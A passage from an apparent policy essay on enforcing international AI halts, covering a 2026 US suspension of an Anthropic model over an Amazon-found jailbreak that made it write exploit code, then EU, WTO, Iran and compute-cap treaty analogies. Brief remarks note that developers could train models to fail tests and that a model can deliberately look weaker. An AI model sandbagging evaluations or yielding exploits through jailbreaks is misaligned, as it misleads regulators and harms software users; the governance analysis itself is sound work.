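The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

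The danger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's position that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised this. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

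Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company ran these tests itself and cites them in its own defence, but its claim is specific, and anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it.

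Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

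The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees the model's weights or code, and that the letter applied a rule about particular countries to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

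The government reversed itself in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. It included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had promised the government earlier access to future models and trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also flagged harmless requests more often. After the first stage, Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. No published standard governed either the start or the end of the suspension.

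Discretion has advantages here. The government acted three days after the release and reversed its decision 18 days later, while the protocol above could take 67 days and has no step for an unforeseen jailbreak. But outsiders couldn't tell whether security was the government's only reason. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government also asked another developer to limit a release that month, though, so Anthropic wasn't its only target. A fixed standard would have let outsiders compare the two cases.

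Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale would be useful, but these companies would be writing a standard for judging their own products.

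A halt agreement could address unforeseen dangers by allowing one emergency stop, which would expire after 14 days unless the assessor confirmed the danger. Under that rule, the June suspension would have either ended on the 26th or continued on the basis of published evidence.

### European deficits, 2003 to 2016

The European Union has used both ordinary and reverse voting to enforce much the same rule. Its members are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3 percent of GDP. In 1995 the German finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed automatic fines for euro countries that broke the limit, but the rules finally adopted required finance ministers to vote at each stage.

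By 2003 Germany and France were both over the limit. In November the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving both a step closer to sanctions, but too few ministers voted in favor. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers agreed instead to put the procedure on hold. The EU's highest court struck down that agreement in 2004, but it couldn't approve the Commission's recommendations in the ministers' place, and governments loosened the rules in 2005.

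After the debt crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule for fines. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days, so two countries that protect each other can no longer stop a fine by withholding their support.

The main test of the new rule came in 2016. Spain's deficit for the previous year was 5.1 percent of GDP against a target of 4.2, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent when it should have been below 3. In May, a few weeks before a Spanish election, the Commission put off its decision. In July the ministers agreed that neither country had done enough to cut its deficit. The standard fine was 0.2 percent of GDP, roughly €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but the regulation let the Commission reduce or cancel it for exceptional economic circumstances or at a country's reasoned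 request. Both countries made such a request, and the Commission recommended fines of zero. Under reverse voting, the ministers could reject that recommendation only by a qualified majority.

The change in voting had moved the political decision from the ministers to the Commission. The Commission may have been right that fining two struggling economies would do more harm than good, and it at least made its decision public and gave reasons. But a country that wanted leniency now had to persuade only one institution instead of assembling a blocking group of ministers.

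Governments had also learned to manipulate their deficit figures. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in 2006 that the deficit limit had led EU governments to use creative accounting, recording some borrowing in ways that added to their debt without appearing in their deficits. In October 2009 a new Greek government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent. Both cases came before reverse voting, so they are evidence about numerical limits, not automatic penalties. Under the 2011 reforms the EU can fine countries for misreporting, and in 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit. Spain was not fined for the deficit itself, perhaps because misreporting is easier to prove and harder to excuse.

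### Trade rulings and the empty appeals body

Until 1995 a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, which has never happened. For nearly 25 years after the change, no losing government, however powerful, could veto a ruling against it.

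The reversal applied to rulings but not to appointments, so filling any of the seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body still requires consensus. The United States blocked one member's reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. Each appeal needs three members, so the body could take no new appeals after two of the last three finished their terms on 10 December 2019. The body now has no members, and a losing country can prevent a ruling from being adopted by appealing to it. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

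An automatic rule can leave a dissatisfied state with no moderate way to object. For example, American officials of both parties had a substantive complaint that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its 90-day deadline. The United States couldn't reject individual rulings, so it had few ways to press this complaint short of stopping the whole system. By stopping it, the United States also lost the chance to enforce rulings it would have won.

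The obvious fix for a body that decides on halts is to make appointments automatic too, either by letting members serve until they have successors or by drawing successors from an approved list. A fallback also helps. In 2020 the EU, China and other WTO members set up their own arrangement for appeals, although it binds only those that join, and the United States hasn't.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

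Of the three regimes, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had the most cleverly designed automatic consequence. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was in serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

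Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same count on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day, New York time. Under ordinary voting, Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions.

The mechanism still depended on someone choosing to use it. Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits on enrichment since 2019, and the Europeans waited six years, until a few weeks before their right to restore the sanctions would expire. They had diplomatic reasons for waiting, but the automatic clause did not make the timing any less of a political choice.

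States also disputed who could trigger it. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the agreement two years earlier, gave notice and claimed that it still counted as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action on the notice. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans' notice was void because they had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and broken their obligations. In October the three declared that the resolution behind the arrangement had expired on schedule. No court could settle the dispute, and the sanctions are weaker because two permanent members consider them void.

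The European case for restoring the sanctions was much stronger than the American one in 2020, because all three European countries were still participants. No veto could stop the clause from legally restoring the sanctions, but the clause couldn't make Russia and China apply them. An automatic halt would face the same problem if the state that had to stop training declared the finding void.

### Does manipulation only move to earlier steps?

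Critics can argue that automatic rules merely shift manipulation to how their triggers are defined and tested, and much of the evidence fits. The EU's reverse vote moved the argument to the Commission's recommendation, the United States attacked the WTO's appointments when it couldn't block rulings, and Anthropic rewrote its thresholds and tests before they could require a pause. In the Iranian case, though, the dispute moved later as well as earlier, from the vote itself to whether its result counted.

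How much an automatic consequence helps depends on how much manipulation increases at the other steps. Suppose a state has an independent 30 percent chance of blocking a justified halt at each of the five steps, from definition to consequence. The halt then goes ahead 17 percent of the time. If an automatic rule secures the last step and nothing else changes, this rises to 24 percent. If the state redirects its effort to the testing step and raises its chance of blocking the halt there to 40 percent, the halt goes ahead 21 percent of the time. The rule still helps unless that chance reaches 51 percent.

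The word "only" is therefore too strong. WTO members complied with many rulings that losing governments could once have blocked. Earlier manipulation is also less precise than a council vote. A state that tries to influence the choice of tests years in advance has to guess which ones its future models will fail, and a state that blocks appointments also stops the assessor from deciding cases that the state would like to win. With a council vote, a state can wait for the result and object only to the findings that hurt it.

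But the critics are right that other safeguards should come first. Halts should become automatic only after the assessor controls which models are tested, the tests are sealed, and the assessor's seats can be filled without anyone's consent. Once a score triggers a halt by itself, every point on the test matters more to the developer, and a developer that can choose which model to submit will use that choice to its advantage. If developers declare their own models and use their own auditors, reverse voting could be worse than an ordinary vote, because it would make an unreliable score legally binding and hard to overrule.

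## Do transparency, competing assessors and shared costs help?

Even when consequences are automatic, states and firms can still manipulate the tests and the definition of the threshold. An agreement could expose this by requiring more information to be published and letting rival institutes test the same models, or it could reduce what states gain from manipulation.

### What to publish

An assessor can publish its methods, results, votes, dissents and deliberations. Each makes a different abuse harder and has its own drawback.

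| What the assessor publishes | Abuse it makes harder | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, before testing | Adjusting a test to suit one country | Developers can prepare their models to fail |
| Full results | Changing data or quoting only convenient scores | Results can reveal secrets |
| Each member's vote | Quietly favouring one's own country | A government can check that its expert obeyed |
| Dissents | Presenting a divided panel as united | A state that dislikes the finding will quote them |
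| Deliberations | Arriving unprepared or arguing carelessly | Members may stop speaking freely |

Votes are the hardest case for transparency. The International Court of Justice reveals how each judge voted, which let researchers measure how often judges side with their home countries. But published votes would also show a government whether a panel member it had bribed or threatened obeyed. Publishing only the total would hide this, unless the vote was unanimous.

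After Olympic vote-trading scandals, figure skating's international federation stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. Eric Zitzewitz found in 2014 that skaters gained slightly more from having a compatriot on the panel after this change. This favours publishing assessors' votes by name, though a government has far more power over a scientist who lives under it than a skating federation has over a judge.

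Publishing results can also weaken an agreement. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing violations of nuclear rules often undermines those rules, because it shows how common cheating is and makes the violators look more threatening. If State B learned that State A had secretly crossed the threshold, it might resume its own training instead of pressing State A to stop. But an assessor that hid a violation to prevent this would be making a political choice, and states would suspect it of protecting some countries more than others.

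### Secrets that publication could reveal

Some test results are too sensitive for a government institute to share even with friendly countries. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies. She sorts the information into three groups:

- Share by default: testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
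- Decide case by case: detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts, and results for models that companies have already released.
- Withhold from the network: results for unreleased models, access to those models, their weights, and reports of cyberattacks on developers.

Competitors can learn from a leaked result which research is worth pursuing, and criminals can use the same methods that testers use to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Companies that fear leaks may also tell their own institute less, at least where no law compels them to cooperate.

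A halt is meant to stop training before a dangerous model reaches the public, so it would depend heavily on results for unreleased models. Thurnherr would not share those results even with a network of mostly friendly governments, though she thinks an institute might share some sensitive information with a trusted ally. For rivals to share the results, they would need either much better protection for secrets or laws that required companies to disclose them.

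A refusal to disclose information is also hard to interpret. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal details of its companies' costs, saying that disclosure would put them at a disadvantage. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, note that the European Union couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting a real secret or hiding a violation. An assessor would have the same doubt about a developer that withheld its training records.

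Leaked test questions usually raise scores, because developers can train their models on the answers. A developer trying to avoid a halt could instead train its model to fail them. The sealed tests in the earlier protocol reduce this risk by keeping tasks secret until after the finding. Once those tasks are public, the assessor has to write and time new ones for the next model. Tasks about making weapons should never become public, so experts from both countries would have to inspect them in a secure room.

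### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The best evidence on publishing deliberations comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. From the 1970s, its staff taped meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from a congressman, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with future ones.

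Members neither chose nor expected this change, so *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) could use it as a natural experiment. The study compared meetings in the four years before and after the change, focusing on the 19 members who were serving at the time. A computer program sorted the words members used into 40 topics, such as inflation and trade. The study separately analysed the first part of each meeting, when members gave prepared views on the economy, and the second, when they responded to the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed.

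The economy and the general style of economic debate also changed in the 1990s, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore looked at whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. Publication should affect newcomers more because their reputations are less established.

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers used more data and covered a wider range of topics. A newcomer's use of numbers rose by about four per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system, an increase equal to half the previous average. In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers made fewer statements, asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The researchers found no similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with an invented date in 1990, so these trends are less likely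 to have started earlier.

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", and the interest-rate discussion did become blander. But newcomers also gained influence over what other members, including Greenspan, later discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. However, they measure influence by whether colleagues took up the same topics, and they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

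They recommend separating prepared statements from open discussion, as the Bank of England does. Its committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Members of an AI panel could write signed assessments before they met. The assessor would publish these with its finding and keep the discussion private.

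A transcript released after five or eight years would come too late to correct a mistaken finding about AI, so the written assessments would have to be published immediately. But an American or Chinese expert might worry more about officials at home reading the assessment than about disagreeing with the chair. Publication could then make panel members conform to their governments' views. The Federal Reserve study can't measure this effect because the Fed's committee largely escaped that pressure.

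### Intelligence that states won't publish

A state that catches another cheating may keep quiet, because publishing the evidence would reveal how it found out. If it published an intercepted message about a secret training run, the cheating state would change how its engineers communicate. Carnegie and Carson give an example from 1978, when the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme but did not publish them. After the United States revealed photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA concluded that the disclosures had made it harder for the country to collect intelligence.

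The accuser can remove the sensitive details, but the claim then becomes much less convincing, because other governments know the accuser has an interest in the outcome and can't check the claim without those details. Carnegie and Carson think an international body can solve this by acting as a "bank vault". A state shows its raw evidence to a few vetted specialists, who compare it with other information and publish only their conclusions.

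The nuclear record gives this idea some support. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But they also think the agency's reforms were made possible by the end of the Cold War, which may have affected nuclear programmes in other ways too.

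Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains that international inspectors and intelligence agencies need each other because the agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden work, while the inspectors have the legitimacy to visit and check a site. He considers sharing information risky for both but critical to verifying arms control.

States would still choose what to put in the vault. Carnegie and Carson expect them to share evidence against rivals and withhold evidence against themselves and their friends. The countries with the largest intelligence services would therefore have the most influence over whom an assessor investigates, even if everything they shared was true.

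The accused also can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that suggested work on a nuclear warhead, but the agency wasn't allowed to give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the documents forgeries. British courts partly address this problem with security-cleared lawyers, who examine secret evidence for the accused but generally can't discuss it with them. The United States and China would each be very unlikely to clear a lawyer whom the other trusted.

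A better compromise would let secret evidence start an inspection but not support a finding. The assessor would have to locate the model and test it in the usual way, and the accused could then challenge the test. This would still conflict with the earlier protocol, which treats refusing access as crossing the threshold. A secret tip about a military base would force State A to either open the base or accept a halt, without knowing why anyone suspected it. The agreement would need to allow managed access, as the chemical weapons treaty does, so that State A could answer the suspicion without showing everything on the base.

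### Tests by rival institutes

Each party could also have its own institute test the same model separately. The theory of cheap talk suggests that advisers with opposite biases can be more informative than one, but only some combinations of their reports would help.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that State A's model has crossed the threshold. State A's institute would rather not find a crossing, so it reports only 60 percent of real ones and gives a false alarm 2 percent of the time. State B's institute wants a finding. It reports 95 percent of real crossings but gives a false alarm 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the four possible outcomes are as follows:

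| State A's institute reports | State B's institute reports | How often this happens | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Crossing | 12% | 96% |
| Crossing | No crossing | 2% | 35% |
| No crossing | Crossing | 31% | 24% |
| No crossing | No crossing | 55% | 0.7% |

When the institutes agree, the council can be nearly sure whether there was a crossing. But in almost a third of cases each institute reports what its government wants. The chance of a crossing then rises only from 20 to 24 percent, so the council would learn very little from weeks of testing.

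Agreement between the two institutes can also be misleading. If both countries have models past the threshold, both governments may prefer that neither institute report it. The institutes may also share a flawed method. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture", in which institutes no longer check one another's work independently. Common methods make results easier to compare but make agreement weaker evidence that a finding is correct.

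The institutes could settle many disagreements by giving more weight to one team's success in getting a model to complete dangerous tasks than to another team's failure. If State B's team succeeds and a neutral team repeats the result with new tasks, State A's lower score probably means that its team didn't try hard enough. If the neutral team can't repeat the result, the council should not rely on it. The parties would have to choose the neutral team and the number of attempts in advance. State B's testers would need access to State A's model, perhaps on a guarded computer in State A.

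The United States and the Soviet Union once used joint measurements to help settle a dispute over a threshold. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists replied that the Americans were overestimating Soviet explosions, because seismic waves travelled more efficiently through the rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than at the American one in Nevada. In 1988 the two countries jointly measured one explosion at each site. They agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

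American and Chinese institutes could start in the same way, by jointly testing an old model from each country. Neither side would risk a halt, and both would learn how much of the gap between their scores came from differences in their methods. Unlike an explosion, however, a model can deliberately make itself look weaker than it is.

Existing joint tests involve countries that already cooperate. American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers found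 that both the strength of a model's safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers varied between languages.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, which include neither the United States nor China, and describes the aim as aligning their methods. Only three members of the network ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found no later exercise published by the network.

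These exercises show that friendly institutes can work out common methods, and that one can drop out without giving anything up. They are weak evidence of how American and Chinese institutes would behave if a result could stop one country's training.

### Giving states less to gain

States would have less reason to manipulate a finding if they had less to lose or gain from it. A common ceiling makes a halt easier for the follower to accept but, by the earlier calculation, gives the leader more reason to delay the finding. It would also start a dispute over whether the leader could keep using chip export controls to slow the follower's progress towards the ceiling.

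Compensation can weaken both sides' motives to manipulate the decision. In the earlier example, a halt costs $10 billion for the state whose model crosses the threshold, and the reduction in danger is worth $8 billion to each state. Suppose the other state pays $5 billion of that cost. If the model really has crossed the threshold, the halting state gains 8 − 10 + 5, or $3 billion, and the paying state gains 8 − 5, also $3 billion. A mistaken halt reduces no danger, so each state loses $5 billion. A rival would therefore lose by making a false accusation unless delaying its competitor was worth more than $5 billion to it.

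The parties would then argue about the size of the payment. Since the early 1990s, a fund under the Montreal Protocol has helped developing countries pay the extra cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That cost includes items with a price, such as new equipment. But only a developer knows what it expected to earn from a model it never trained, and it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

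Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories earned valuable credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. Some appear to have produced more of the gas to earn credits for destroying it, and the EU banned these credits from its carbon market from 2013. A state might likewise start an expensive training run to be paid for stopping it. Fixing the payment in advance, below the real cost of a halt, would reduce this temptation.

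Sharing the benefits of advanced AI weakens the fear of coming second. Suppose the winner of the race gains $100 billion, the loser gains nothing, and a catastrophe would cost the leader $2 trillion. The leader should give up its lead if the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent. If the winner has to hand over 30 percent of its gains to the loser, winning is worth only $40 billion more than losing, and the leader should give up its lead if the chance is above 2 percent.

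But the states would have to agree on what to share. If State A gave State B's companies free use of its best model, those companies could train their own models on that model's answers. Sharing income would avoid that, but State B would still depend on State A for the technology and on its promise to keep paying.

A joint international AI project would give both states more control. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers relaxing the limits on AI development for such a project once it exists, while keeping them for everyone else. He points out that a state whose participation was required would gain considerable power to keep the limits in force. The project could also become powerful compared with any of its members, which might deter them from creating it.

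### Reviews and exits

A halt is easier to accept if it can end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies what would end the treaty altogether. Their rules mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. He assumes a cap on training compute agreed by China and NATO members, but a halt triggered by an AI's capabilities would raise many of the same problems.

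He rates several conditions for relaxing the cap. In the table, accuracy means how well a condition shows that the danger has really fallen.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | How a party could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Prepare to train rapidly as soon as the limit ends |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Stage an incident to keep the limit |
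| Safety research and other preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Dispute whether the progress is sufficient |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties hadn't agreed on conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An end date makes the leader less afraid of losing its whole lead and the follower less afraid of staying second permanently, so both would have less reason to fight the original finding. But if the agreement ends unless everyone accepts an extension, a state that wants to resume training only has to reject every proposal. A state that benefits from the halt could use the same tactic to prolong it if the halt continued by default.

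Scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months, would prevent a state from reopening the question whenever it liked. But everyone would also know when to lobby and when to have favourable test results ready. Developers could rush to finish a training run before a review that might tighten the limits, as the nuclear powers rushed to test before the 1958 moratorium.

Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct, so members should have time to respond. A lawful exit weakens the motive to corrupt a finding, because a state that considers the agreement intolerable can leave openly.

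It also creates disputes over which reasons for leaving are valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognize the withdrawal. In a halt agreement, a state could claim that a finding against its own model was an extraordinary event. If State A gave notice as soon as its model could complete 32-hour tasks and resumed training four months later, it could have a model that can complete 64-hour tasks eight months after the finding.

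The agreement could prevent this by suspending a state's right to withdraw while a finding against it was pending or in force. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar rule, under which a member involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. No member has tried to leave that treaty and no state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so the rule has never been tested on a state with much to gain by leaving.

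## Would a compute limit or an unconditional ban be harder to manipulate?

Most of these safeguards protect a judgement about what a model can do. Negotiators could avoid relying on that judgement by limiting training compute or banning frontier training altogether. Neither rule would depend on a test score, so nobody would need to argue about elicitation, harnesses or cheating.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the most detailed proposal of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would cap training compute, track AI chips and restrict research that could make the cap useless.

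Advocates of a compute limit would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time tests show that a model is dangerous, it already exists and may be impossible to contain. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that developers are less likely to cross a compute limit by accident, because they can estimate compute before training starts, and that outsiders can check the total by monitoring chips. Compute is also harder to fake than a test score, because a developer can't undo operations its chips have already performed.

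### How the agreement would work

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run at the cap would cost only around a million dollars. MIRI set the limits far below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and it calls even 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble. People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap.

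For verification, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors there would check how the chips were used through cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work, and would track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

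The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under a director-general would run the system. The director-general could change the compute limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

### What states and firms could still manipulate

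The start date would be the first target for manipulation. The agreement would let companies keep their existing models, much like a freeze in place, so a developer would gain by finishing its largest run just before the agreement took effect. American companies would keep their best models while Chinese companies could not train equivalents, although Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its technological lead under the agreement.

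Developers could also exploit the rules for counting compute. The draft closes one gap by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by using less precise arithmetic. But it limits each run without specifying whether successive runs on the same model count together, so a developer might evade the limits by splitting its training into several runs. The draft also defines training as adjusting a model's parameters, which seems to leave out compute spent on generating training data with another model. That could matter a great deal, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on compute for research and development.

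A state could also hide chips. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Both council members would have to consent to a special inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would still use its own intelligence agencies to look for cheating, but finding a suspicious building wouldn't guarantee access to it.

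The technical body could allow larger runs for safety tests, medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that the director-general considered safe. A company might seek this exemption by describing a general model trained on biology as a medical one. In the monitored range, the American or Chinese inspectors could withhold approval from any run in any country. The draft sets no deadline for their decision, so they could delay a rival's harmless project.

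The research restrictions require much of the judgement that the cap was supposed to remove. Officials would have to decide whether a project "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or only improve a specific application. Governments could dispute these decisions as easily as a capability finding. Research is also harder to monitor than training, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers.

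### Better algorithms and longer thinking

The restrictions on research exist because better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount fell threefold each year, then after two years a developer could stay within the 10²⁴ cap and still train a much more capable model, one that would have needed nine times as much compute when the two years began.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts it at two to six times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models to estimate about three times. Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60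 times for recent models. That estimate includes training done after a model's initial training, which many older estimates leave out.

The last column below shows how long it would take before a training run too small to require monitoring could match one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run at the cap can do after two years | Time until an unmonitored run matches today's cap |
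|---|---|---|
| 2 times | What once took 4 times the cap | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 100 times | 2 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

These rates come from years without a cap, and a cap might slow them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds much smaller gains at small scales, perhaps only 20-fold in a decade for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. But those runs are a hundred-millionth the size of the cap, so they are weak evidence about runs near 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of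 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

Developers can also make a model more capable after its initial training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For an existing model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, so most fine-tuning would fit within MIRI's limit.

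A model can also do more if its user lets it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that works this way, which would be within MIRI's cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft mainly controls training, and that controlling how people use models would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much. If an agreement started later, its negotiators would have to reconsider that judgement, because people could keep using stronger models.

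### Who can change the cap?

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to keep that ability out of reach. If it falls tenfold, they would have to lower the cap by 90 percent. Under MIRI's draft, either country could veto each cut. A state that wanted a looser agreement could therefore block every cut and let the cap become less restrictive as algorithms improved, though its vetoes would be on record.

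Negotiators could reverse this default by scheduling a yearly cut to the compute limit that took effect unless both countries agreed to cancel it. They would have to choose the rate in advance, and each country could cite whichever estimate suited it.

Companies would also press for a higher cap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so developers would feel that a fixed cap made them give up more each year. Governments can also abandon a compute threshold quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that President Biden introduced one in an executive order in October 2023 and that President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

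### An unconditional ban

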